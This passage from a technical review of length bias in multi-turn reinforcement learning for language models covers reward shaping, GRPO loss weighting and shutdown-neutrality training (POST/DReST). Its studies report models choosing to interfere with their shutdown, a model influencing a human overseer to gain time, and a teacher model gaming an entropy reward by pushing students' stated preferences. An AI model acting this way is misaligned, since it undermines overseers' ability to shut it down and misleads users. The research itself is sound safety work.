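γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁.

With discounting, the additions over a three-turn episode are

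(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Both intermediate potentials cancel. After n turns the total is γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀, whatever happened in between.

All episodes of a task start with the same Φ₀, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If an episode never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, γⁿΦₙ shrinks to zero for any γ below 1. Shaping then changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

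When an episode ends after n turns, the term γⁿΦₙ remains, and it depends on when and where the episode ended. To guarantee that shaping never changes the ranking, this term must be the same for every ending. Without discounting, any constant final potential works. With discounting and episodes of different lengths, the final potential must be zero. If it were 1 at every ending and γ were 0.9, an episode of two turns would gain 0.81 and one of ten turns only 0.35, so shaping would favour finishing early.

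A final potential of zero means that the agent loses all its remaining potential on the last turn. In the example, without discounting, the agent that stops after turn 5 receives 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, then −0.9 on its last turn, for a total of −0.5. An agent that stops after turn 2 receives 0.2 and then −0.7, which also totals −0.5.

Added rewards that always have the same total can still speed up learning if training credits each turn separately. Without discounting, the additions from turn t onwards sum to −Φₜ₋₁, so the turn's credit is the usual sum of rewards from turn t onwards minus the potential just before it. That potential acts as an estimate of how well the agent was already doing. Standard GRPO doesn't get this benefit, because a constant added to every episode's score cancels out.

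### Lessons with a reward for learning about the student

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated lessons to compare rewards for levels with rewards for changes. A language model plays a teacher, and a second model plays a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. The teacher doesn't know which. A reward model rates the finished lesson without taking the student's preference into account.

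To encourage the teacher to find out and adapt, Wan and colleagues added a curiosity reward at every turn. A classifier with seven billion parameters reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each preference. Let pₜ be the probability it gives to the student's true preference after turn t. They tried several rewards, including

- the level of accuracy, pₜ − 0.5
- the change in accuracy, pₜ − pₜ₋₁
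- the change in log accuracy, log pₜ − log pₜ₋₁.

They multiplied the curiosity reward by 9 before adding it to the rating.

Conversations became longer during training with the level reward. They did not when the teacher was trained on the change in log accuracy, which Wan and colleagues explain by noting that further turns earned no additional reward. Both results are consistent with the stopping rule for sums. Once the classifier predicts the preference with near certainty, each further turn adds almost 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 under the level reward and nothing under a reward for changes.

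Two lessons from the paper illustrate the difference. The teacher trained on levels first asks how the student learns best, and the student answers that they like stories and games. The teacher then proposes one story about book-loving animals after another, and the lesson ends after nine messages without the teacher introducing anything to learn. The teacher trained on changes in log accuracy announces a lesson on the circulatory system, asks about the student's preference, and builds a superhero story around the heart, sending seven messages in total.

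Wan and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare pairs of lessons, once for how well the teacher adapted to the student and once for the general quality of the conversation. The baseline was a teacher trained only on the rating of the finished lesson.

| Curiosity reward | Adapts better than baseline | Higher quality than baseline | Higher quality than level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of accuracy | 63% | 40.5% | – |
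| Change in accuracy | 75.25% | 40.25% | 54.5% |
| Change in log accuracy | 74% | 57.5% | 81.25% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the level reward harms quality by prolonging lessons. Their strongest evidence is that rewarding the change in log accuracy won 81.25% of comparisons with the level reward. But that reward both replaces levels with changes and takes a logarithm. Without the logarithm, the change reward won only 54.5% of comparisons with the level reward, and did no better against the baseline. Their comparison of conversation lengths also uses the logarithmic version. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding levels lengthens conversations, but weaker evidence that switching to changes improves their quality.

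The averages also combine very different results for different students. The teacher trained on changes in accuracy adapted better than the baseline in 94% of comparisons when the student preferred stories, but in only 56.5% when the student preferred hands-on activities.

Another reward, based on entropy, increased with the classifier's certainty, whether or not the classifier was right. In one lesson, the student says that they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too", and from then on suggests experiments and models, which the student welcomes. The reward encouraged the teacher to make students look alike instead of finding out how they differ. The teacher adapted better than the baseline in 96% of comparisons for students who preferred hands-on activities, but in 0.5% for those who preferred stories. Its lessons still beat the baseline's on general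 quality 64.75% of the time. Rewarding either the level of a progress measure or the change in it works poorly when the agent can raise the measure without making progress.

Wan and colleagues built a second task, in which an adviser has to choose the best of eight exercise plans for a user. They report results only for a scripted adviser, which asks between two and five questions, depending on the answers, and succeeds 88% of the time. A reward for changes in log accuracy can suit conversations like these, which need different numbers of questions. If the classifier starts with equal probabilities and ends certain of the right plan, the changes add up to log 8, or about 2.08, whether the adviser needed two questions or five.

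### Whether the curiosity reward changed the best policy

Wan and colleagues state that rewards for changes leave the best policy unchanged. They rely on a theorem by Eck and colleagues (2013), which extends potential-based shaping to agents that are uncertain about something hidden, such as a user's preferences. But Wan and colleagues state the theorem for a discounted sum over infinitely many steps, and their lessons have a finite number of steps.

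Their definition of the reward doesn't set the potential to zero at the end. Without discounting, the changes in accuracy over a lesson of n turns therefore add up to

9 × (pₙ − 0.5),

which can be as high as 4.5. This is a bonus for the classifier's accuracy when the lesson ends. It can change the best policy, because a teacher would earn it for discovering the student's preference even without making any use of it.

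The bonus removes the incentive to keep talking once the classifier's accuracy can't improve further, but the reward still depends on length. The teacher has an incentive to continue while it can still raise the classifier's accuracy, and to stop if its next message would lower it. If training also discounts rewards, earlier gains count for more. The teacher trained on changes in accuracy learned to ask about the student's preference in its first message.

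The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the curiosity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The rating of the finished lesson ignores the student's preference, and Wan and colleagues say that optimizing it harms adaptation. If the claim held, a perfectly trained teacher would adapt no better with the curiosity reward than without it. The 75.25% win rate must therefore come from a changed objective, training that stopped short of the best policy, or both. The choice of models to test may also have contributed. For each reward, Wan and colleagues shortlisted several versions of the model with the highest curiosity rewards, then picked the one with the best conversation quality.

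A designer who wants the teacher to adapt may welcome the bonus. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but the best policy would then maximize a rating that does not depend on the student's preference.

### Training an agent to be indifferent to length

An agent that gets more reward by running for longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to remove this reason with a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length episodes, but none between episodes of different lengths.

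Under a behavioural definition of preference, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Giving long and short episodes equal scores isn't enough to make an agent choose between them at random, because an agent with nothing to gain either way may still choose the long episode every time.

Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward function that pays the agent for varying the length, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. The game takes place on a grid with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown, so pressing the button leads to a longer episode. In episode i of the series, collecting a coin of value c earns

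λᵃ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ × c / m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length in this series. The number m is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in an episode of that length.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer episode. In one grid, the best short episode collects a coin worth 2 and the best long episode a coin worth 4, but both have c / m = 1. An agent that spread its choices evenly would have chosen each length (i − 1) / k times so far. The power of λ reduces the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than that and increases it for one chosen less often.

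With λ = 0.9 and two episode lengths, an agent that chose the short episode first gets a factor of 0.9⁰·⁵ = 0.949 for choosing it again and 0.9⁻⁰·⁵ = 1.054 for switching to the long one. After ten short episodes in a row, the factor is 0.59 for another short episode and 1.69 for a long one.

Alternating between lengths would give a higher total, but the agent cannot see or remember earlier episodes, so it can only choose at random. If it chooses the long episode with probability q each time in a series of two, the chance that the two lengths differ is 2q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. At that value, an agent that always collects the best coins has an expected total of 2.001, compared with 1.949 if it always chooses the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one episode, a policy that maximizes the expected total chooses every length equally often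 and collects as many coins as possible within each.

They measure the two halves of this behaviour separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's episode has length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is

Σ Pr(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

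where C is the discounted value of the coins collected. Each term compares the agent's expected coins at length l with the most that any policy could expect at that length.

### Results in grids and with language models

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine small grids. These agents store separate numbers for each situation instead of using a neural network. In the main example, an episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more episodes than agents trained on an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. But each agent dealt with only one grid.

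In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. The table gives averages over five training runs from a later version of the paper.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
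| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents trained with DReST chose lengths much more randomly, though not evenly. For comparison, an agent that chooses one of two lengths 79% of the time has a neutrality of about 0.74.

The DReST agents' higher usefulness on new grids surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choices kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids. Consistent with this, the agents trained on the ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids and less useful on the new ones. The usefulness measure may also explain some of the difference, because it weights each episode length by how often the agent chooses it. An agent that always takes the long episode is scored only on long episodes, while a DReST agent is scored partly on short ones, which may be easier to play perfectly.

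For language models, Cullen and colleagues replaced the grids with written choices. In the later version, each training prompt describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offers four options, a good or bad result after a short or long run. They trained two models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,048 such prompts. On 500 prompts about other kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose a bad result.

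A harder test asked whether the models would pay to change when they were shut down. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a speech that scores 9. It can spend time on raising the chance of a late shutdown to 70%, but both scores then fall by one. Its expected score would rise from

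0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5.

An agent that maximizes its expected score would therefore interfere, but one that is neutral about length would not, because interfering makes the speech worse no matter when the shutdown comes.

| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.620 | 59.4% |
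| Qwen, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.0% |

Training didn't just make the models more random, since that would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5. But a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 is still far from zero. Llama also generalised too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when this improved the result at every length, whereas Qwen still favoured influencing it in those cases. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain time in 91% of cases before training and 47% after.

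The models in these experiments choose one labelled option, and the long run is only described in the prompt. The results show that DReST can change a stated choice about length, but no model had to carry out a task over many turns and decide at each turn whether to continue. Cullen and colleagues name agents that operate computers and websites as a next step.

### What indifference costs

The main objection to POST is that longer episodes are often better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares a useful and neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best within each episode length ignores that it could choose a length that lets it achieve more.

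In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4 and a neutral agent averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad points out that putting more coins within reach of the longer episode can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins lost, but as a share of what the best agent collects, the loss approaches one half with two lengths, because the neutral agent still takes the long episode half the time. With k lengths of which only one is valuable, the share approaches 1 − 1/k.

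In the six-reward example, DReST would make the agent choose evenly among the six stopping points, for an average reward of 2.3. After subtracting 0.5 per turn for the burden on the user, the average would be 0.55, compared with 0.8 for always stopping after turn 3. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to keep a user talking, but it would also ignore the user's needs when deciding when to stop.

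Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would match the ordinary meaning of "usefulness" better than their measure does. They reject that alternative because an agent would have to prefer longer episodes to score well on it, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

Thornley and colleagues also argued that an agent trained this way would choose at random in the training games but not as an assistant in the real world. There, the agent rarely picks an exact length, because its actions lead to a range of possible lengths with different probabilities. They argued that a POST agent would pursue its goals without sacrificing anything to shift those probabilities.

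That answers only part of the objection. In the speech example, a neutral agent doesn't choose at random, but it still gives up an expected score of 6.5 for one of 6.0. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to measure how well neutral agents perform when length counts.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance rests on assumptions that its proponents have not yet supported. For example, an agent that cares about human preferences may treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a safeguard for agents whose other goals turn out to be wrong, and such an agent may not care about the request. They concede that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably might be as hard as giving it the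 right goals, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard.

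## Length bias that enters through the training update

Training can give an agent a length bias even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In many implementations, the update gives each episode's advantage a weight that depends on how much the agent wrote. The effect is clearest with an undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, because any length bias must then come from the update.

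### Why dividing by length favours long failures

Shao and colleagues designed GRPO for single responses. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, a paper on training language models through strategic games, write out its objective. It averages over the tokens of each response first, and then over the G responses in the group. If response i has Lᵢ tokens and an advantage of Aᵢ, each of its tokens therefore has a weight of

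Aᵢ / (G × Lᵢ).

Suppose half of the responses in a group are right, so that right ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Leaving out G, which is the same for all responses, each token has a weight of −0.005 in a 200-token wrong response and −0.00125 in an 800-token wrong response.

Dividing by the number of tokens L changes what training optimizes, even though both wrong responses have the same total weight. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and multiplying this sum by a score f makes training raise the average of f. Giving every token a weight of A / L multiplies the sum by A / L, so training raises the average of A / L instead of the average of A.

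| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Advantage / tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| Right, long | +1 | 800 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 800 | −0.00125 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 200 | −0.005 |

A short and a long wrong response can receive the same reward, but an update that divides by length penalizes each token of the long one less. Averaging turn rewards has a similar effect, because extra turns reduce the weight of low rewards from early turns.

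The preference for short right responses works in the opposite direction. If a share q of the responses is right, with length L₊, and the wrong ones have length L₋, the average of A / L is

√(q(1 − q)) × (1/L₊ − 1/L₋).

This is zero whenever the two lengths are equal, so lengthening all responses alike does not increase it. The average rises only if correct responses get shorter or incorrect ones get longer. A model can achieve this if it can partly tell whether an attempt is going well, for example by continuing to write after it finds a contradiction in its reasoning.

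### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Two methods from 2025 remove the division by each response's own length. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which divides every response's loss by the same constant and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced DAPO, which averages the loss over the tokens of all responses. DAPO also changes how the model samples its attempts and how GRPO limits the size of each update.

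The table compares the three rules on a group of two responses, a correct one with 200 tokens and an incorrect one with 800. The constant for Dr. GRPO is 1,000 tokens.

| Rule | Per token, right | Per token, wrong | Total, right | Total, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | +0.0025 | −0.000625 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| DAPO | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.00025 | −0.00025 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

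Under both corrections, a token in the wrong response has the same weight, apart from its sign, as a token in the right one, so a long wrong response no longer gets a smaller penalty per token. DAPO's divisor still grows slightly when one response gets longer, but this hardly matters in a batch of several hundred responses. Dr. GRPO also avoids amplifying small per-turn penalties, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

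The corrections make all tokens count equally, which has the side effect of giving longer responses more total weight. In the example, the wrong response now has four times the total weight of the right one.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines this side effect in agents that solve mathematics problems by running Python code. A three-billion-parameter model trained with token averaging reached 39.0% accuracy after 200 training steps, then fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. Failed episodes averaged 1.13 tool calls in the first 200 steps and 2.03 afterwards, while successful episodes averaged 1.13 and 1.16. Failed calls prolonged the episodes. In tests at step 500, the model made another call after 89.4% of first calls that failed, but after 11.9% of those that ran correctly.

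Every call in a failed episode has a negative advantage, even if the code ran correctly. To measure the effect of the averaging rule, the paper summed the weighted advantages of all tool-call tokens in each of the 500 training batches. The total was negative in 80.8% of the batches with equal weight per token, but in only 8.2% when recalculated with equal weight per episode.

The recalculation changes only the averaging, so it isolates averaging's effect on the update. It cannot show that token averaging caused the decline in accuracy, because no matching training run gave each episode equal weight. More direct evidence comes from testing an adjustment that raises the advantages of tool-call tokens just enough to keep their total from being negative. Leaving this adjustment out of the paper's full method lowered a smaller model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 33.2% to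 30.3%.

The same paper compared Dr. GRPO with a multi-turn version of GRPO. Dr. GRPO had an average accuracy of 29.0%, against 28.6% for GRPO. It was better on three benchmarks and worse on the other three, with one training run per method. The comparison provides little evidence about the original length problem, because the GRPO baseline already averaged over all tokens together, and the comparison doesn't include response lengths.

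### When one episode becomes many training rows

Some training systems feed the model a whole multi-turn episode as one long text, which takes more compute as the text grows. Others make each turn a separate training example, or row, with a shortened history, so an episode of 50 turns becomes 50 rows.

Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, study how this affects an episode's influence in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object, with a limit of 50 turns. In one example, a model attempts a task twice. It succeeds once after writing 1,663 tokens over 14 turns, and fails once after writing 6,446 tokens over 50 turns.

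| What counts equally | Weight of the success | Weight of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50% | 50% |
| Rows | 21.9% | 78.1% |
| Tokens | 20.5% | 79.5% |

The choice matters at two points in the update. The first is the calculation of the advantages, which uses the group's average outcome. If the software copies an episode's outcome to all its rows and then averages over rows, a long episode counts many times in that average.

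Let yᵢ be the outcome of episode i and nᵢ its number of rows, and let E stand for the average over episodes. The average over rows is E[ny] / E[n]. It differs from the average over episodes by

E[ny] / E[n] − E[y] = (E[ny] − E[n]E[y]) / E[n] = Cov(n, y) / E[n],

where the covariance Cov(n, y) is negative if longer episodes tend to have worse outcomes. For a success with one row and a failure with three, E[ny] is 0.5, E[n] is 2 and E[y] is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the average over rows is 0.25 lower than the average over episodes, at 0.25 instead of 0.5. If successes and failures have equally many rows on average, the two averages are the same.

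A lower average puts each success further above the average and each failure closer to it. Under the rule given earlier from *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, counting rows multiplies the advantage of a success by √3, or 1.73, and that of a failure by 1/√3, or 0.58, if failures have three times as many turns as successes. For the ALFWorld pair, where failures have 50 turns and successes have 14, the factors are 1.89 and 0.53.

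According to the same paper, the released code of Search-R1 and AgentGym-RL computes the average over episodes, while Agent Lightning and several other systems compute it over turns. All of them average the loss over tokens.

Length matters a second time when the loss is averaged. With token averaging, the failed ALFWorld episode supplies 79.5% of the loss. By the same algebra as before, averaging over tokens instead of episodes changes the loss by the covariance between an episode's token count and its average loss per token, divided by the average token count.

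### Correcting one error without the other

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction for each point. Outcome alignment counts each episode once when it computes the average outcome. Mass alignment averages the loss within each episode and then across episodes, so every episode has the same total weight.

The two errors nearly cancel for the pair of ALFWorld episodes. The last column of the table is the average advantage, weighted by each episode's share of the loss.

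| Correction | Advantages (success, failure) | Shares of the loss | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1.89, −0.53 | 20.5%, 79.5% | −0.03 |
| Outcome alignment only | +1, −1 | 20.5%, 79.5% | −0.59 |
| Mass alignment only | +1.89, −0.53 | 50%, 50% | +0.68 |
| Both | +1, −1 | 50%, 50% | 0 |

Counting rows reduces the failure's advantage, and token averaging increases the failure's weight by about as much. Outcome alignment alone removes the reduction but leaves the added weight, so the update mostly discourages what the agent wrote. Zhang and colleagues' training records show the same pattern of signs for all four versions.

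They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with each version. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed after 150 updates.

| Correction | 1.5 billion parameters, one run | 3 billion, first run | 3 billion, average of two further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.4 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Outcome alignment only | 38.3 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Mass alignment only | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| Both | 82.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

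With both corrections, success rose by 9.4 and 7.0 percentage points in the first two comparisons and by 16.0 in the third. The tests used 128 tasks, so seven points correspond to nine tasks, but the improvement appeared in all the runs. The gains were smaller with two other training algorithms instead of GRPO, where success rose from 88.3% to 89.8% and from 65.6% to 70.3%.

Outcome alignment alone lowered the result by 35 points for the smaller model and 12.5 points for the larger one. In the two further runs, it lowered the result in one and left it unchanged in the other.

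A standard result about policy gradients helps explain the harm. A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average out to zero over everything it might write. Subtracting a constant b from all rewards therefore doesn't change the expected update, only its noise. If g is an episode's gradient, the noise is smallest when

b = E[g²R] / E[g²],

an average of the rewards R in which episodes with large gradients count more. If g² grows in proportion to the number of tokens, this is the average reward over tokens. For the ALFWorld pair it is 0.205. Averaging over rows gives 0.219, while averaging over episodes gives 0.5. On this argument, counting rows was close to the best choice for a loss that averages over tokens, and outcome alignment alone made the update noisier.

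Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They recomputed the update for several fixed batches of episodes, changing only which corrections they applied. In the ALFWorld batches where failures were at least twice as long as successes, outcome alignment alone made the update 1.9 to 2.6 times as large as the original. With both corrections, the update was 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as the original and pointed in nearly the same direction.

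### Whether equal weight per episode is a correction

The result about constants has another consequence. With a loss that averages over tokens, neither way of computing the average outcome gives the agent a reason to prefer long or short episodes. The choice affects the noise and the size of the steps. (This holds for large groups and the first step on each batch, before the limit on updates takes effect.)

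Mass alignment favours short successes and long failures because it divides each episode's loss by the number of tokens in that episode. Dr. GRPO and DAPO removed the same division at the level of a single response.

In ALFWorld, this may do more good than harm. Failed episodes often reach the 50-turn limit already, so they can hardly get longer, while the preference for short successes rewards the agent for finishing sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with the larger model, mass alignment alone shortened episodes earliest, and both corrections together shortened them less. They caution that the average length also falls because more episodes succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the preference for short successes and how much from a better balance between successes and failures.

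In contrast, AsyncWebRL, a 2026 method for training web agents, divides by a constant instead of by an episode's number of turns. Zhang and colleagues say this makes long failures count more, so the agent learns to finish efficiently. Both methods can shorten episodes, the first by favouring quick successes and AsyncWebRL by discouraging slow failures. In a task where the agent can fail after any number of turns, only the first would make a slow failure preferable to a quick one.

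Results were mixed on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with a limit of 15 turns. Failed episodes on WebShop are not consistently longer than successful ones, so the corrections have less bias to remove. With both corrections, the smaller model's success rate rose from 65.6% to 70.3%, but the larger model's fell from 64.8% to 57.0%. In two further runs with the smaller model, average success rose from 47.3% to 58.2%, although the average over all of training fell slightly. Without the corrections, the smaller model's success rate differed by 18 points between the first run and the later ones, which is more than any effect of the corrections on this task. Part of that difference may come from the tests, which used some randomness in the first run and none in the later ones.

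Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of WebShop that gives 10 points for a fully correct purchase and ends the episode only on success. Applying both corrections raised the larger model's success rate from 64.8% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't treat the comparison with ordinary WebShop as a causal test. The new reward widens the gap between success and failure, but the new ending rule also changes how long failures last, and there was only one run.

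### Normalizing turn rewards before or after adding them

When an agent receives rewards during the episode, the update can introduce a length bias even earlier, while computing the advantages. Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for rewards on intermediate steps that standardizes all the individual rewards, then sums them from each step to the end.

Suppose one episode earns a reward of 1 in its only turn, and another earns 0, 0 and 1 in three turns. Both have a total of 1. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so standardizing changes each 1 to +1 and each 0 to −1. The short episode now has a total of +1 and the long one −1.

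Subtracting the mean turn reward from each turn's reward before summing makes every below-average turn lower the total, as a per-turn penalty would. The designer never chose this penalty, and its size changes with every batch, whereas the designer can set the discount factor or the size of an explicit per-turn penalty.

Yuan and colleagues reverse the order by first adding up the rewards from each turn to the end of the episode, then subtracting the average of these sums. In the example, all four sums are 1, so every advantage is zero. They also compute the average separately for each player in a game, because moving first often helps, and they don't divide by the standard deviation.

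They compare this with MT-GRPO, which comes from the work by Wei and colleagues in which the agent always searched in the first turn and answered in the second. MT-GRPO standardizes the rewards of each turn separately, so that it compares the reward in turn 5 only with other episodes' rewards in turn 5. (*When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses the same name for a different method, which copies an episode's final reward to all its turns.)

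Comparing rewards turn by turn works well when every episode has two turns, but when lengths vary, fewer episodes remain to compare at later turns. If only two of eight episodes reach turn 9, standardizing their rewards gives +1 and −1 however small the difference, and if only one does, its standardized reward is zero. Yuan and colleagues expect this to make training unstable. They also object that MT-GRPO uses a turn's immediate reward and can leave out its later consequences.

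To test this, they wrote their own version of MT-GRPO and trained a four-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe with each method. Both models then played six games, including five they had not trained on. Kuhn Poker and Leduc Hold'em are simplified forms of poker, and Hanabi is a cooperative card game. A score of 100 means perfect play.

| Game | Add, then normalize | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 50.1 |
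| Connect Four | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| Kuhn Poker | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 43.0 | 39.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 20.1 |

Adding first gave higher scores in five of the six games. When the models worked with copies of themselves on mathematics and science questions, it scored only about one percentage point higher, with 75.0% against 73.8% in a debate format and 80.2% against 79.1% in a cooperative one.

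The results favour adding first, but they don't show that varying length was the problem. Tic-tac-toe games differ little in length, since each player makes two to five moves. The winner is also known only after the last move, so a method based on immediate rewards gives earlier moves little credit for winning. This could explain the difference even if every game had the same number of moves. Yuan and colleagues don't report game lengths for either method, or how much the results vary between training runs.

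Their loss still averages within each turn, then over the turns of an episode, then over episodes. Every episode therefore has the same total weight, as under mass alignment, so a token in a long game counts for less than one in a short game. Adding before normalizing removes the hidden per-turn penalty from the advantages but not the length bias from the loss.

Their reward also contains a length term. Each turn earns up to 0.5 for a short reply, falling to zero at 2,048 tokens, plus 0.05 for correct formatting. Because these bonuses are positive and add up over the turns, they slightly favour longer games with shorter replies. When Yuan and colleagues removed the bonus for short replies, the average reply grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens, and the Mini Hanabi score dropped from 50.5 to 38.2. The share of Mini Hanabi games lost because a reply was too long rose from 9.6% to 20.4%. In this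 game, the bonus for short replies thus mattered about as much as the choice between the two ways of computing advantages.

### Separating the reward from the update

The dispute over whether length bias comes from the reward or the update has no single answer, because the two can offset each other. Suppose a success earns 1, each turn adds 0.02, and the group's average score is 0.6. A ten-turn success scores 1.2, and one harmless extra turn raises this to 1.22. If all turns have the same number of tokens and all tokens have the same weight, the extra turn raises the episode's advantage (before division by the standard deviation) from 0.60 to 0.62, so the update favours the longer success.

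With equal weight per episode, the update divides each episode's advantage by its length. The ten-turn success gets 0.60 / 10 = 0.060 per turn and the eleven-turn success gets 0.62 / 11 = 0.056, so the update favours the shorter one. A researcher who tested only this weighting might conclude that summing turn rewards doesn't prolong episodes.

To separate the two sources of length bias, an experiment would therefore have to test every combination of several reward rules and several loss rules and measure episode length. The arithmetic gives a different prediction for each combination.

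| Reward | Equal weight per token | Equal weight per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome alone | No pressure on length | Shorter successes, longer failures |
| Sum of small positive turn rewards | Longer episodes | Longer failures; successes may get longer or shorter |
| Mean of turn rewards | Fewer turns that lower the episode's mean | The same, plus shorter good episodes and longer poor ones |

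Episode length should differ mainly between rows if the reward is the main source of length bias, and mainly between columns if the update is. The first row best isolates the effect of the update, because its reward contains no information about length. Zhang and colleagues' four versions come closest to this design, but they varied how the update computes the average outcome, not the reward rule.

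The task would need to let the agent stop at any turn, and failures would have to end well before the turn cap, unlike in ALFWorld. Successes and failures need separate length measurements, because the average length of all episodes falls whenever more of them succeed. Turns and tokens also need to be measured separately. The 18-point difference between WebShop runs suggests that each combination needs several training runs.

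A first step that takes less compute would be to record one batch of episodes and calculate, for every combination, whether the update makes the agent more or less likely to stop at each turn. Zhang and colleagues and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* already recalculate updates on recorded batches, but they measure the size of the update and the weight on tool calls, not how the update changes the likelihood of stopping.

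## Whether longer interactions are worth having

Pressure towards long episodes does harm only if the extra turns are worth less than the time they take. Researchers disagree about the value of extra turns. Some treat a long conversation as a sign that the user is enjoying it, while others treat every turn as a drawback. Length can also indicate a hard question or a confused agent.

### Conversation length as a reward

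When a chatbot has no fixed task, no checker can determine whether a conversation succeeded, so researchers looked for signals in the user's behaviour. The simplest signal is whether the user keeps talking.

Yu, Black and Rudnicky (2017), in *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content*, built a system that promotes a superhero film. It has eight kinds of task message, such as asking whether the user has seen the film, and it can also make small talk. Its training reward is a weighted sum of four measures:

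- how well each reply fits the conversation
- whether the conversation stays on one topic for at least ten turns
- how many different words the two sides use
- how many turns the conversation lasts.

They justify the last measure by assuming that the more users want to interact with the system, the better it is. The second and third measures also favour long conversations. A conversation must last at least ten turns to stay on one topic for ten turns, and an extra turn can raise the count of different words but never lower it.

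They then asked 150 crowd workers to talk to one of three versions for as long as they liked.

| Version | Average turns | Task success | Engagement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task messages only | 5.3 | 23% | 2.3 |
| With small talk, considers the last three turns | 13.0 | 70% | 4.0 |
| With small talk, considers the whole conversation | 15.8 | 78% | 4.4 |

Users reported more engagement with the versions they talked to for longer, which supports treating length as a sign of engagement. But the versions also differed in what the system could say and how much of the conversation it considered, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the length term in the reward. Task success also depended on length, because it was defined as the user receiving all the task messages, and five turns are too few to deliver eight messages. Delivering them all mainly benefits the film's promoter.

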